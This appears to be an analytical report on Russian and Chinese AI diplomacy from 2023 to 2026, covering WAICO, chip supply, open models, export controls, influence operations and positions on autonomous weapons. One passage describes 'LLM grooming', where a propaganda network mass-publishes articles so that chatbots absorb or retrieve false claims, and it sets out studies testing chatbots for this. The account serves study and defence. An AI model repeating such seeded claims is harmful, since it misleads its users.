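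These rules matter more than the statement of aims, because they determine how much control China will have. In the Asian Infrastructure Investment Bank, which China also proposed and hosts, votes depend largely on capital. China holds about a quarter of the votes, and the most important decisions need three-quarters, so China can block those decisions alone. If each WAICO member has one vote, China will have to persuade the others, though a host that pays most of the costs can have considerable influence without a formal veto. Xinhua's Chinese service reports that members will follow the principles of sovereign equality, mutual respect and consultation. This suggests equal votes but does not confirm them.

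Under Russian law, parliament must ratify a treaty on membership of an international organisation if the organisation's decisions legally bind Russia. Prime Minister Mikhail Mishustin instead accepted the WAICO agreement by government decree, so Russian lawyers presumably expect WAICO's decisions to be recommendations.

Chinese officials have given the same impression. They described WAICO to Xinhua as a platform for exchange and cooperation which leaves members free to work with third parties and puts no "unnecessary" constraints on their development of AI. They plan three lines of work:

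- Capacity-building has priority, through policy exchanges, technical cooperation, training and joint research, so that developing countries benefit equally from AI.
- WAICO is to match supply with demand among its members, encourage cooperation between their industries and support shared open-source projects.
- In global governance, it is to uphold the UN Charter, support the UN's role and help carry out the Global Digital Compact, a set of commitments on digital technology that UN members adopted in 2024.

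WAICO is not a UN body, and Chinese officials say only that it will explore cooperation with the UN, but the UN secretary-general, António Guterres, attended the signing. In Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026), he calls WAICO a "natural development" of the Global AI Governance Initiative that Xi announced in 2023. He also said that AI could not be governed by "a handful of countries or a handful of companies". This was the closest he came to the Russian-Chinese complaint, and it also applies to China, which is one of the few leading countries on any count of models or compute.

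### Xi's speech at the World AI Conference

The conference ran from 17 to 20 July. Shanghai Municipal Government's *WAIC 2026 seals major deals, deepens global ties* (2026) reports that 102 countries and international organisations sent official representatives. Many governments therefore came to Shanghai to discuss AI but did not sign the agreement the day before the conference opened.

In his opening speech, Xi presented WAICO as China's answer to "the call of the Global South" and as a milestone in the history of AI. A month later, the Chinese diplomat Sun Xiaobo quoted other parts of the speech at length in *Remarks by Sun Xiaobo, Coordinator for Artificial Intelligence Affairs* (2026). Xi called AI a new engine of economic growth. He wanted countries to agree soon on a framework for governing it, help developing countries build their capacity, and avoid "new historical injustices in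 the AI field".

He was more specific about the dangers of AI than the two governments had been in May. He said AI must "remain under human control at all times". Sun added that some models could reportedly attack critical infrastructure and that all countries should work together against misuse.

Xi also said that humanity's common values should shape the values of AI. Sun explained this to mean that AI should not reflect only the civilisation of one region or the culture of one country. Putin had made a similar complaint about Western models in 2023, while Chinese diplomats usually talked about the gap between rich and poor countries. By 2026 China was making both arguments. A model built on common human values might still offend a government that wants one built on its national tradition. Sun gave the example of China helping other countries to develop models in their own languages, which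 avoids this problem.

### Who stayed out

Neither the United States nor any member of the European Union signed. Ludovika, a publication of Hungary's University of Public Service, attributes the American absence to the Trump administration's hostility to regulating AI. It argues that the EU already has a binding law, the AI Act, whose approach is probably incompatible with WAICO's, and that the Council of Europe, a larger group of European states, promotes regulation based on human rights.

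The first explanation is weak if WAICO has no power to regulate, because a government that dislikes rules would lose little by joining. Rivalry with China explains more, since the American action plan had recommended countering Chinese influence in such bodies.

The point about human rights is stronger, because the Chinese summary of the agreement mentions a "people-centered principle" but not human rights. A European government could reasonably ask what that principle would mean for facial recognition or censorship. Researchers at the University of Lodz had already criticised Chinese diplomats for leaving such terms undefined.

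But European commitments did not rule out WAICO membership. Georgia signed the Council of Europe's convention on AI and human rights in September 2024 and the WAICO agreement in July 2026. Serbia, a Council of Europe member and EU candidate, was among the first 29. WAICO membership does not appear to prevent a country from accepting stricter rules elsewhere, so the EU states' decision to stay out was at least partly political.

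### Access for poorer countries or influence for China

Supporters of WAICO argue that the countries most likely to use AI developed elsewhere have the least say over it. 经济日报's *人工智能全球治理重在行动* (2026), a commentary in a Chinese state newspaper, says that developing countries are seriously under-represented in AI governance and that the existing arrangements are fragmented. The Kazakh president, Kassym-Jomart Tokayev, said in Shanghai that WAICO could become a leading international institution for AI. Kazakhstan sent its minister for AI to sign the agreement.

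The argument has some basis. *全球南方视角下的大金砖人工智能合作* (江, 2026), a Fudan University study of AI in the BRICS countries, points out that the Group of Seven rich democracies began drafting principles for advanced AI in 2023 through its Hiroshima process. Companies also adopt the EU's rules worldwide because they want to sell in its market. Developing countries have to adapt to these rules without having helped to write them. The study adds that American and European governments seldom discuss technical assistance when they talk about governing AI. That criticism is too harsh, since the American-led UN resolution of March 2024 was partly about spreading AI's benefits to poorer countries.

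However, training and policy exchanges can improve access only to a limited extent. In Ethiopia, according to the same study, about 55% of people had electricity in 2022 and only a quarter use the internet. A country in that position needs power stations and data centres before it needs WAICO membership, and the organization's official plans do not address who would pay for this infrastructure.

Founding a new organisation also fits poorly with the complaint about fragmentation, because the UN General Assembly had created a scientific panel and a Global Dialogue on AI less than a year before. China answers that WAICO will do practical work and that the UN will remain what Sun in August called the "main channel" for governance. That division is sensible in principle, but global governance is also one of WAICO's three lines of work.

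The case against WAICO is that China can use it to gain influence, which would make it the kind of geopolitical tool its promoters criticise. This is most plausible in its matching of supply and demand. China is very probably the largest supplier of AI among the members, with an industry that Xinhua values at over 1.2 trillion yuan (about $175 billion) in 2025. Even a neutral matching service would therefore mostly introduce buyers to Chinese companies, and members could come to depend on those companies' systems.

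The American programme to export complete AI packages could have a similar effect. Trump made dominance a stated aim of that programme, which China has not done with WAICO, and members of a treaty organisation have some say that customers of an export programme lack. But the purpose of an export programme is explicit, and an importing government knows which side it is negotiating with.

China's strongest reply is that members remain free to buy from anyone, and several already do. The Fudan study reports that Indonesia is building data centres with both Microsoft and Alibaba Cloud. Brazil runs training programmes with Microsoft and IBM while a Chinese company expands a memory-chip plant near São Paulo. Brazil's minister for public-sector innovation, Esther Dweck, attended the signing, according to Brasil de Fato's *China é o primeiro país a ratificar criação de Organização Mundial* (2026).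 For governments like these, WAICO is another source of technology and perhaps a way to get better terms from the Americans.

Open-source projects also limit a supplier's power, but cloud services, hardware and maintenance contracts do not. Which of these WAICO promotes will therefore largely determine whether it makes its members more dependent on China.

The May accusation covers only a state that already dominates, so it does not apply to WAICO, but that is hardly a defence of the organisation. WAICO is plainly a "geopolitical tool" in the ordinary sense, because it serves China's foreign policy as most governments' foreign aid serves theirs. But so far it has not given China a means of coercion. To coerce a member, China would need to withhold something valuable that WAICO provides, and in November 2026 its officials were still talking about getting the organisation to work in practice.

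### The May wording in other international texts

Russia had an early opportunity to spread the accusation on 18 June 2026, four weeks after the Beijing summit, when it adopted a joint declaration in Kazan with the Association of Southeast Asian Nations (ASEAN). ASEAN's *Kazan Declaration 2026* (2026) contains nothing about dominance, monopolies or geopolitical tools in AI. AI appears only in the tenth of its 16 points, as part of "science and technology, including artificial intelligence", in a list of fields for cooperation that also includes farming and tourism.

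The closest phrase is in the preamble, where the signatories affirm a common aspiration towards "a just multipolar world". Russia got its preferred description of the international order, but not the accusation that accompanied it in Beijing. A sentence aimed at the United States would have had little chance of adoption, because ASEAN works by consensus and its members include the Philippines, an American ally, and Singapore, a founding member of Pax Silica.

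Yet at least four ASEAN members (Brunei, Indonesia, Laos and Vietnam) signed the WAICO agreement within the next six weeks. They were evidently willing to join a Chinese-led organisation that offered training and technology, and nobody required them to criticise Washington in return.

APEC is even less likely to adopt the accusation, because the United States is a member and the forum also decides by consensus. MLex's *APEC leaders approve South Korea-proposed AI Initiative* reports that the leaders approved a programme on AI for 2026 to 2030 at the end of the meeting where Xi promoted WAICO. South Korea proposed the programme, and China and Russia accepted it alongside the United States. Even in their May statement, China and Russia had treated AI in APEC only as a matter of practical cooperation.

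Developing countries had already raised much of the same concern at the UN in milder terms. When the General Assembly created the scientific panel and the Global Dialogue in August 2025, Iraq spoke for the Group of 77 and China, the main bloc of developing countries. *联合国大会通过决议设立全球人工智能治理新机制* (潘, 2025) reports that the Iraqi delegate called for fair access to AI, full participation by developing countries and respect for sovereignty. He also wanted to keep the gap between countries from widening, but did not accuse anyone of causing it. Denmark, speaking for the EU, also welcomed the new bodies as useful to developing countries.

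The first Global Dialogue was due in Geneva in July 2026, the same month as the WAICO signing. Any state can take part, and the scientific panel was to present its yearly report there. So European governments could support a larger voice for poorer countries at the UN without joining a Chinese organisation. China could also support the UN bodies while building its own organisation.

Russia and China should find support most easily in BRICS, where at least five of the eleven members (Brazil, China, Indonesia, Iran and Russia) signed the WAICO agreement. The Fudan study lists three motives for the group's cooperation on AI: economic development, greater influence over international rules, and escape from the West's control of technology and monopoly over rules. The study also has a section on the suppression of AI in BRICS countries by some Western states, which is close to the accusation in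 the May statement.

But the study also gives strong reasons for caution. India has committed about $1.25 billion to a programme that includes buying Nvidia chips, and its government works with Amazon, Microsoft and Google. Brazil and South Africa want to speak for developing countries themselves, while Russia focuses on a multipolar order and on promoting rules. The members also differ in how much they depend on Western technology, how they regulate AI and what they mean by digital sovereignty. The study expected the 2026 BRICS summit to make progress mainly on uses of AI in farming, health care, finance and energy, where a statement about hegemony would not help.

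Chinese officials also continued to make the accusation on their own. At a UN event in the Chinese city of Xi'an in August, Sun warned against allowing "individual countries and a small number of enterprises to monopolize AI resources". The word "monopolize" recalls the criticism of technological monopolies in the 2024 joint statement, but Sun's warning covered companies as well as countries. This version is likely to appeal to more governments than the one Putin and Xi signed, because a state that buys American chips and values American protection may still worry about depending on three or four firms.

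## 2023 to October 2026: Russian and Chinese practice compared with the statement

Since 2023, both Russia and China have done things that could fall under "geopolitical tool", a phrase the statement does not define. China supplies materials and models to much of the world, while Russia is mainly a customer, above all of China.

### Chinese chips for a Russian model

On 1 January 2025 the Kremlin published an order from Putin telling the government and Sberbank, Russia's largest bank, to develop cooperation with China on AI. Sberbank is involved because it makes GigaChat, the country's flagship AI model. During the May 2026 summit its chief executive, German Gref, told Russian television that he hoped to run GigaChat on Chinese chips, but he did not say which ones. Bryanski reported for Reuters that ByteDance, Tencent and Alibaba were rushing to order the most advanced Chinese chip, Huawei's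 Ascend 950, so Sberbank would have to compete with China's biggest internet companies for it.

Russian companies have since reached the testing stage. CNews' *Группа Rubytech протестировала российские LLM на китайских GPU* (2026) reports that Rubytech, a Russian supplier of server systems, tested Russian language models on Chinese processors in August. Ведомости's *ПАКи с китайскими GPU могут выйти на российский рынок в 2027 году* (2026) reports that complete systems with Chinese chips may go on sale in Russia in 2027, but that the industry does not expect them to replace Nvidia's on a large scale. In September, CNews reported that Chinese manufacturers had raised the prices of new AI chips by up to 50% in two months, and that the sharply rising cost of memory from foreign suppliers was hampering their efforts to build alternatives to Nvidia. In mid-November, CNews' *Россия ищет замену Nvidia*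 (2026) still described Russian companies as suffering from "chip hunger" and compared the Chinese options for them.

Many of the AI chips that reach Russia therefore still seem to be American, and Chinese traders help to deliver them. WireScreen's *The Malaysia–Hong Kong–Russia Chip Pipeline*, published in November 2026, identifies several Chinese companies that claim to resell restricted Nvidia chips to Russia through warehouses in Hong Kong. At least one says it has obtained them in Malaysia. These advertisements do not prove that the chips were delivered, but Russian companies have certainly found sellers. RBC-Ukraine's *Russia purchased more than €100 million worth of Nvidia chips* cites the Finnish broadcaster Yle for that total, which covers the period since the invasion of 2022. The true figure is probably much higher, because the Indian company that sold servers to Russia in 2024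 supplied about 8,000 H100s, which would have cost about $200 million even at a conservative $25,000 each.

*While the U.S. flip-flops on chip sanctions* (Ahmed, 2026) argues that American export controls are creating the conditions for a chip trade between China and Russia. The controls have certainly created the demand, but the supply is doubtful while Huawei cannot make enough chips for Chinese customers. The Chinese government wants its own AI companies to catch up, so it has little reason to have Sberbank supplied before Alibaba.

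### Chinese designs in Russian models

Russia has gained more from free Chinese software. In February 2025 the Russian search company Yandex disclosed that it had started training YandexGPT 5 Pro, one of its main models, from the published parameters of Alibaba's Qwen. T-Bank, a large online bank, has also built its own open models on Qwen. Russian companies are short of compute, and building on an existing model takes far less of it than training one from scratch.

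Sberbank trains GigaChat itself but appears to have learned from a Chinese design. It released GigaChat 4 on 26 November 2026 with 708 billion parameters, and the model uses 41 billion of them for each piece of text. Faisal (2026) reports in *Russia's Sber Releases GigaChat 4* that the network chooses among 256 specialised parts, called experts, and always uses one more. DeepSeek published a model with the same arrangement of experts in December 2024. Following a published design is legitimate and common, and it gives Beijing no power over Sberbank.

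Russian developers acknowledge that they still lag. Anton Frolov, who leads Sberbank's work on generative AI, told the state news channel Vesti in October 2026 that Russian models were about six months behind Chinese ones and perhaps twelve behind the best American ones. He blamed poor access to advanced chips, which he said the Americans had in effect "monopolised". Gref had given the same six-month estimate in September and feared that the lag would persist, according to the radio station Govorit Moskva. He said that winning companies need a great deal of computing power to run many experiments at once. Yandex's head of AI development, Alexander Krainov, agreed that conditions were difficult, BFM.ru reports. All three work for companies that sell AI, so they are more likely to have understated the gap than exaggerated it.

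Putin claims that Russia is one of only three countries able to develop their own AI models for sensitive fields such as government and defence, according to a news report carried by Euronext. This claim is hard to reconcile with Yandex's use of Qwen and with the international counts, in which South Korea came third in 2025.

According to the same report, Sberbank has offered its model to countries of the Global South that want to close the digital divide. In October 2026, Ведомости reported the bank's view that open AI models are an instrument of influence on the world market, and that building a foundation model is comparable in difficulty to a nuclear or space programme. Seven weeks later the bank, which the Russian state controls, published GigaChat 4 under a licence that lets anyone use, change and sell it.

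Sberbank used the word "instrument" when talking about markets, and Russia has no dominant position in AI to maintain, though an American official could still quote the word against Russia. An open model is also a weak means of control. Faisal points out that American sanctions on Sberbank limit who can use GigaChat 4 despite its generous licence, which in practice gives the United States some control over who uses a Russian model abroad.

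### From the Bishkek meeting to the October communiqué

Putin raised AI with Xi again on 31 August 2026, when they met at the SCO summit in Bishkek. According to the Russian state agency RIA Novosti, he said that digital innovation, "including AI technologies", opens new opportunities for both economies and that Russia intended to work on it with China. AFP's *La Russie souhaite coopérer avec la Chine sur l’IA* (2026) accurately described this in its headline as a wish. Three days later in Vladivostok, RIA Novosti reported, he welcomed China's initiative to unite the world's efforts on AI and prevent its risks, but neither remark included a new project.

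Supporters of the partnership say the two countries complement each other. Zhang Zhehao of the Shenzhen Artificial Intelligence Industry Association told a forum in Kazan in August that China had experience in applying AI, while Russia was strong in basic science, algorithm theory and training mathematicians. Sputnik quotes him as proposing joint work in industry, public services and research. The argument is reasonable because mathematical talent is one of the few things Russia can offer that China might want, but Russia loses any mathematicians who move to Shenzhen.

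The prime ministers, Li Qiang and Mikhail Mishustin, were more specific when they signed a joint communiqué in St Petersburg on 21 October. China Daily's *China, Russia eye ties in AI, other frontier sectors* (2026) presents AI as one of the new drivers of development on which they agreed. In the full Chinese text from Xinhua, AI takes up about half a dozen of the items on science and technology, with further mentions under standards and construction. The two governments plan to:

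- use WAICO to exchange experience of governing AI, while each regulates the technology under its own laws;
- write operating rules for a committee of experts on AI cooperation, under a working group that already exists;
- hold an academic conference on AI in China in 2027 and support joint research, the training of engineers and an international school of machine learning;
- send Russian officials to study China's experience with civilian AI, for the first time in 2027;
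- align national standards for AI and develop international ones together.

Another item is a pilot project in federated learning for industry, environmental protection and medicine. Federated learning lets several institutions train a shared model without pooling their data. Each institution trains a copy on its own records and sends only the changes in the model to a coordinator, which combines them before the next round. Hospitals use the technique to protect patients' privacy, and it also suits two governments that want to cooperate without handing over their data.

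The software mechanism that Putin and Xi had agreed to explore in May had made no visible progress. In October the prime ministers encouraged companies and developers to use open-source code and build joint projects, but did not mention a mechanism. None of the AI items deals with chips or data centres, which Russian developers say they need most.

| Field | Done by November 2026 | Still intended |
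|---|---|---|
| Chinese chips for Russian models | Tests by a Russian company | Complete systems on sale, perhaps in 2027 |
| Software | Agreement to explore a mechanism | Joint open-source projects |
| Government contacts | Working group on AI | Rules for the expert committee, study visits in 2027 |
| Research | Agreement on a federated learning pilot | Conference in 2027, joint projects and training |

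The presidents had little to do with what the left-hand column lists. Most of the practical benefit to Russia has come from Chinese companies that publish their models worldwide, and Russian developers would have had those models without any joint statement.

### Suspicion, sanctions and dependence

Each government has good reasons to avoid working too closely with the other. In June 2025 *The New York Times* reported on an internal planning document from the FSB, Russia's security service, in which counter-intelligence officers call China "the enemy" and warn that it is trying to recruit Russian spies and scientists. Such officers would have a say over the use of Chinese software in Russian industry. There is also a technical obstacle. From Cyberia points out that the programs replacing Western software in Russia are built largely on open-source code from Western or international teams,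 and much less on Chinese code. Russian officials nonetheless often call dependence on Western software a new form of colonialism.

American sanctions are a second limit. In December 2023 President Biden authorised secondary sanctions, which punish outsiders for dealing with a sanctioned country, against foreign banks that handle business for Russia's war industry. During 2024 many Chinese banks delayed or refused payments from Russia. Sberbank has been under full American blocking sanctions since April 2022, so a Chinese company that sells it chips risks its relationships with its own banks and suppliers. Huawei has less to lose than most companies because the United States blacklisted it in 2019, but this isn't true of the banks that would process the payment.

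This supports Russia's complaint about American dominance more strongly than the chip ban alone does, because Washington can discourage even a sale between two countries that both reject its sanctions. However, its leverage over such a sale comes from the dollar, not from AI.

The third limit is Russia's own weakness. China accounts for about 40% of Russia's goods trade and close to 60% of its imports, according to Deryugina and Shepotylo (2026), in *China's Support for Russia*. They write in support of Ukraine and want the European Union to put pressure on Beijing, so they have reason to stress the imbalance, but the trade figures confirm it. Chinese customs put trade with Russia at about $228 billion in 2025, a little less than Putin claimed in May and under 4% of China's worldwide total of more than $6 trillion. Trade had fallen from about $245 billion in 2024. It grew by 28.4% year on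 year in the first eight months of 2026, China Daily reports.

In *Сравнительное исследование условий развития и международной политики стран-членов БРИКС*, Ignatov (2026) describes Russia's computing systems as critically dependent on foreign equipment, with domestic components lagging behind demand. Ignatov, who works at an academy attached to the Russian presidency, calls China a key partner in AI. He also finds that China is the only BRICS member without an acute problem obtaining data-centre hardware, so the others cannot easily help Russia diversify its suppliers.

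The prime ministers address this worry in the communiqué, where they describe the relationship as equal and recall that the 2001 treaty bars either country from using economic or other pressure against the other. China has thus given Russia the kind of legal promise that the two governments did not give anyone else in the AI paragraph. But a supplier can get its way without pressure, by serving other customers first or raising its prices, as Chinese chipmakers did in September. Lozinskaya sees the Chinese side as reluctant to let mutual dependence grow, which leaves Russia the more dependent of the two.

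China has not so far used AI to dominate Russia, but Russian policy has moved from fear of a foreign monopoly towards reliance on one foreign supplier. Sputnik's *Russia and China Move to Shape a Fairer Global AI Order* (2026) says both countries promote technological sovereignty. For Russia, that would require being able to leave this supplier.

### China's controls on rare earths

China has more leverage over the chip industries of the United States and its allies, which need its minerals, than over most countries' AI models. In August 2023 it began requiring licences to export gallium and germanium, two metals used in semiconductors. On 3 December 2024 it banned their sale to the United States, one day after Washington restricted China's access to high-bandwidth memory. In April 2025, during the tariff dispute with Trump, it extended the licence requirement to seven rare earths.

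On 9 October 2025 the Chinese commerce ministry went much further. Foreign companies would need its permission to send goods made outside China to a third country if certain Chinese rare earths made up 0.1% or more of their value. The ministry planned to decide case by case on applications linked to four things:

- logic chips of the 14-nanometre class or smaller
- memory chips with at least 256 layers
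- the equipment and materials for making either kind of chip
- research on AI with potential military uses

China intended in principle to refuse all foreign military users. Its method closely follows the American foreign direct product rule, which Washington uses to control chips made in Taiwan. Both governments claim authority over foreign factories whose products contain or depend on something from their own country.

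Trump responded by threatening an additional 100% tariff. After he met Xi in South Korea on 30 October, both sides backed down, and the ministry suspended the October rules until 10 November 2026. The April 2025 licence requirements stayed in force. When Putin and Xi signed their statement in May 2026, China's broadest control over the AI supply chain was suspended but not repealed.

Beijing presents these measures as defensive. The ministry said in October 2025 that they were lawful and not a ban, and that it would license civilian uses. It accused the United States of provoking them with new restrictions, including a 29 September rule that extended the American blacklist to companies at least half owned by companies already on it. The timing supports this account, since several of China's controls closely followed American ones. The suspension also suggests that Beijing wanted the rules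 partly as something to trade away.

But the United States also calls its own controls defensive. Neither a rare-earth licence nor a chip licence is a use of AI, but if withholding an input counts as using AI as a geopolitical tool, both countries' controls qualify. China also has a dominant position to maintain in rare earths. The October rules come closer to the conduct the two signatories condemn than anything else either has done since 2023. They come closer still to the "disrupting" of the AI supply chain that both governments opposed in May 2025, five months before China announced the rules.

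China has not gone as far as the United States. The American chip controls have been in force since 2022 and are meant to keep a competitor behind, whereas China suspended the October rules before most of them took effect. Under those rules, however, a company outside China would have faced the same loss of supply over a dispute in which it had no part.

### The sale of Manus

China also restricts the export of AI itself. In August 2020, while the United States was trying to force the sale of the video app TikTok, the Chinese government added personalised recommendation algorithms to its list of technologies that need an export licence. The buyer of TikTok's American business therefore could not take over the software that selects the videos without a licence.

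In the Manus case, China extended this from software to a whole company. Manus makes an AI agent, a program that carries out tasks such as research or coding with little supervision. Its Chinese founders built it in China and moved the business to Singapore in 2025. That December Meta, the American owner of Facebook, agreed to buy the company for a reported $2 billion or more. In January 2026 China's commerce ministry said it would examine whether the deal complied with the rules on exports, technology transfer and foreign investment. In April China's economic planning agency prohibited the purchase and told the parties to undo it.

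Chinese officials described this as ordinary enforcement of the law. Many governments screen foreign takeovers, and the United States has blocked Chinese purchases of American technology companies for decades. China's action reached unusually far, however, because Manus had already moved its headquarters abroad. The agent also relied partly on American technology in its early months, when it ran on Claude, from the American company Anthropic, and on adapted versions of Qwen.

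The case is a poor example of the use of AI as a geopolitical tool that the May statement condemned, because China protected an industry by keeping a promising company from an American competitor, without putting pressure on any other country. The case also fits poorly with the promise to develop AI "for all", since the founders and their investors learned that a firm with Chinese roots may not be free to join a foreign one.

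### Chinese models and surveillance systems abroad

China's best evidence that it does not want to monopolise AI is the openness of its models. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (Longpre et al., 2025) found that Chinese developers accounted for about 17% of downloads from Hugging Face, the main public library of AI models, over the latest year in the study, slightly more than American developers. A company or government can refuse a customer access to a model on American servers, but not to a copy of Qwen or DeepSeek that the customer has already downloaded.

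Critics reply that the models come with Chinese political rules built in. *Alliance russo-chinoise dans le domaine de l'intelligence artificielle* (Linke 2023), a report for the French defence ministry, describes the draft law that required AI products in China to reflect "core socialist values" and to contain nothing that might subvert state power. The final rules of 2023 kept the requirement. In September 2025 the US government's AI testing centre, CAISI, reported that DeepSeek's models repeated misleading Chinese government narratives about four times as often as the American models it tested. CAISI is part of the Commerce Department, which also runs the chip controls, and its report encouraged the use of American models. However, anyone can check the basic finding by asking DeepSeek about the Tiananmen massacre of 1989.

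Outsiders can correct this in an open model by retraining it, which they cannot do with a closed one. In February 2025 the American company Perplexity published a version of DeepSeek's R1 that it had retrained to answer such questions. Few users will take the trouble, and most people who talk to DeepSeek use its own app, which runs on the company's servers in China. The company sees what they write and controls the answers they get. The openness of Chinese models is therefore a good answer to the charge of withholding technology, but a weaker one to the charge of political influence.

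Surveillance systems create a more lasting tie, because a city that has bought thousands of cameras with their software and storage from one company will probably return to it for repairs and extensions. Feldstein (2019), in *The Global Expansion of AI Surveillance*, found Chinese companies supplying AI surveillance technology, such as facial recognition and "safe city" camera networks, in 63 countries, and American companies in 32. Chinese offers often came with cheap loans. Linke notes strong demand from governments in the Middle East and Africa, and warns that China could set an example for authoritarian states. He writes that Russia applied what it had learned from digital surveillance during the pandemic to suppressing its opposition and mobilising for war.

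The harm in these cases falls mainly on the citizens of the buying country, whose own government ordered the system. That is a serious objection to the trade, but it differs from the one Putin and Xi raised against the United States. Their objection would apply to China if Beijing used the contracts to extract political concessions, for example by threatening to withdraw maintenance. The sales make such coercion possible, but by themselves they show only commercial success and a willingness to supply governments that others refuse.

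### Influence operations

Covert propaganda fits the phrase "AI as a geopolitical tool" more literally than any export licence, because its operators use AI. The known cases differ considerably in reach.

On 8 October 2026 OpenAI said that it had banned accounts behind a Russian campaign in Latin America. The Record (2026) reports in *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* that the operators ran a front research centre there, staffed by local people who apparently did not know whom they worked for. The operators used ChatGPT to fake leaked documents. Some of their claims spread so widely that officials had to deny them, which does not happen with most such campaigns. The plausible institute and its real employees probably added at least as much to the campaign's credibility as the AI did.

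OpenAI identified the operators as Russian, but that does not prove that the Russian government gave the orders. It could identify them only because ChatGPT runs on OpenAI's own servers, where the company can monitor for abuse. This is a small example of Farrell and Newman's "panopticon effect", exercised by a company. Operators can avoid this monitoring by downloading an open-weight model, and the exposure of campaigns that rely on ChatGPT gives them a reason to do so.

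The Pravda network consists of some 150 websites that republish material from Russian state media and pro-Kremlin channels in dozens of languages. The American Sunlight Project, a research group that tracks disinformation, estimated in early 2025 that the network produced at least 3.6 million articles a year. Hardly anyone reads them, and the group suggested that they were meant for machines, a practice it called "LLM grooming". If the web contains enough copies of a claim, language models may absorb it in training or find it when they search for an answer.

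NewsGuard, an American company that rates the reliability of news sites, tested this in March 2025. It asked ten chatbots about 15 false claims that the network had spread, and put each claim in three ways, from a neutral question to a request for help in spreading it. Of the 450 answers, about a third repeated the false claim and 56 (12%) linked directly to Pravda articles.

*LLMs grooming or data voids?* (Alyukov et al., 2025) reached a much less alarming conclusion. It found disinformation in 5% of 416 answers from four chatbots and references to Pravda sites in 8%, sometimes only to warn against them. The references came mostly in reply to narrow questions that reputable media had not covered. On this view, the chatbots used Pravda sites because they found no reputable sources, and the network had not changed what the models had learned.

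The two studies' findings are closer than their headlines suggest. They found similar shares of links to the network, and the large difference in repeated falsehoods is probably due in large part to the questions they used. NewsGuard chose claims that the network was known to promote and included prompts designed to produce a bad answer, while Alyukov and colleagues used questions closer to what an ordinary user might ask. NewsGuard's result shows how models can fail, but the later study is a better guide to how often they do. Both tested models that are now well over a year old. If the problem is live search, developers can largely fix it by excluding the network's known sites.

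Moscow denies running covert campaigns abroad. Putin has also complained since 2023 that Western models are biased against Russia, an argument that would partly excuse the Pravda network. John Mark Dougan, an American propagandist who lives in Moscow, said in January 2025 that spreading Russian narratives could change AI worldwide. Someone who believes the models are already slanted may see this as restoring the balance. But a government can correct a bias by publishing under its own name, whereas the network's sites present themselves as local news.

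China's best-documented operation of this kind concerned Taiwan. Microsoft reported in April 2024 that a group it links to the Chinese state, known as Storm-1376 or Spamouflage, had posted fake audio during the campaign for that January's presidential election. The audio made Terry Gou, the founder of the electronics manufacturer Foxconn, seem to endorse another candidate after leaving the race himself. Microsoft said this was the first time it had seen a state-backed group use AI-generated material to try to influence a foreign election. YouTube removed the recording before many people had heard it, and Lai Ching-te, the candidate Beijing most opposed, won. China rejects such accusations and regards Taiwan as part of its own territory, so it does not consider the election foreign.

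All three operations used AI for geopolitical ends, but the accusation of May 2026 does not cover them because of the word "maintain". Russia does not dominate Latin America or the world's chatbots, and China was trying to change Taiwan's politics, not preserve a position there. Putin and Xi worded their objection to cover the leading power's export policy but not a weaker power's forged documents, though most people would find the forgeries a more obvious misuse of AI.

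## 2024 to November 2026: military AI in Russian and Chinese diplomacy

Putin and Xi oppose the use of AI for dominance and, in the same paragraph, reaffirm "further cooperation on the military application" of the technology. Earlier talks suggest that the two governments mainly had diplomacy in mind. Some readers took the phrase as a plan to build military AI together. Digital Watch, for example, reported an intention to deepen collaboration on the "development and application" of military AI, but the phrase in the statement covers only application.

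### The talks of 2024 and the military sentence

Early in 2024, Russian and Chinese officials met in Beijing to compare their assessments of military AI. Zhou reports that they also discussed each side's doctrine and agreed to coordinate more closely in the Group of Governmental Experts on lethal autonomous weapons. The Russian foreign ministry saw a need for further close cooperation "both in the bilateral format and in the relevant multilateral platforms", above all in the expert group. In May 2026, the two presidents signed a statement reaffirming cooperation through the same two channels, and the Chinese text names the same group. The publicly known cooperation had consisted of consultations.

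According to a summary by Friends of Socialist China, the statement also has a passage on the armed forces, in which the two sides promise more joint exercises and more joint sea and air patrols. A plan to build weapons would fit better in that passage than in a sentence about an expert group that negotiates limits on weapons.

There is some evidence of joint work on weapons, though not on AI. Reuters reported in September 2024 that a subsidiary of the Russian arms maker Almaz-Antey had developed and tested a long-range attack drone in China with help from local specialists. The next month the United States imposed sanctions on two Chinese companies over Russian drone production. In June 2025 Ukrainian military intelligence described another Russian drone, the V2U, which uses AI to find and choose its targets. Its computer combines an Nvidia module with a Chinese-made board. These are commercial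 parts, so they show that Russian weapons makers rely on Chinese suppliers, but not that Chinese engineers helped design the drone.

Neither government has announced a joint programme for military AI. They may be keeping one secret, or they may distrust each other too much to start one. A joint programme would require each side to show the other its software and battlefield data, and Russian counter-intelligence officers already suspect China of recruiting Russian scientists.

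### What each country would ban

China has said for years that it supports a legal ban on lethal autonomous weapons, which Russia and the United States do not. In 2018 it specified that the ban should cover their use, which would leave states free to develop them. In a working paper of 2022 it divided autonomous weapons into "acceptable" and "unacceptable" ones and gave the unacceptable ones five characteristics:

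- they carry enough explosive or other payload to kill;
- no human intervenes or has control at any point in the mission;
- nobody can stop them once they have started;
- they kill regardless of conditions and targets;
- they learn from their surroundings and extend their own abilities beyond what people expected.

If a weapon must meet all five criteria in China's definition to be banned, the ban would cover almost nothing that an army would want. Commanders have little use for a machine that they cannot call back and that may attack their own troops. International humanitarian law, which governs conduct in war, already forbids indiscriminate attacks. A drone that chooses its own targets but can be switched off would remain legal.

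China's approach has some advantages. Its division of autonomous weapons into two classes resembles the idea of banning some and restricting the rest, which has gained support among other governments, according to Palayer and Bruun (2025) in *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security*. Military powers might also accept a narrow ban. In 1995 states banned blinding laser weapons before any army had used them, and that protocol had 111 parties by May 2026.

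In 2025 Russia sent the UN secretary-general its views on military AI in *Документ Российской Федерации во исполнение резолюции ГА ООН 79/239*. It sees no convincing grounds for new restrictions or bans, or for adapting humanitarian law, which it says already applies in full. It considers even voluntary rules of conduct premature. It also argues that highly automated weapons should not form a special category, because automation makes them precise enough to comply with the law.

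Russia also warns against sorting weapons into "bad" and "good" ones according to the political preferences of one group of states. It evidently means Western governments, but the objection applies equally to the Chinese working paper. The Russian foreign ministry had said after the Beijing talks that the two countries' approaches were close. Both countries dislike Western initiatives, but their positions on whether the law needs to change are much less close.

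### Human control

Russia does accept that people must control these weapons. It says an operator or a higher-level system should be able to intervene and switch them off, and that the officer who gives the order bears responsibility. Control can also mean limiting the types of target, or how long, how far and on what scale a weapon operates. But Russia holds that each government should choose its own methods, which need not include direct control by a person.

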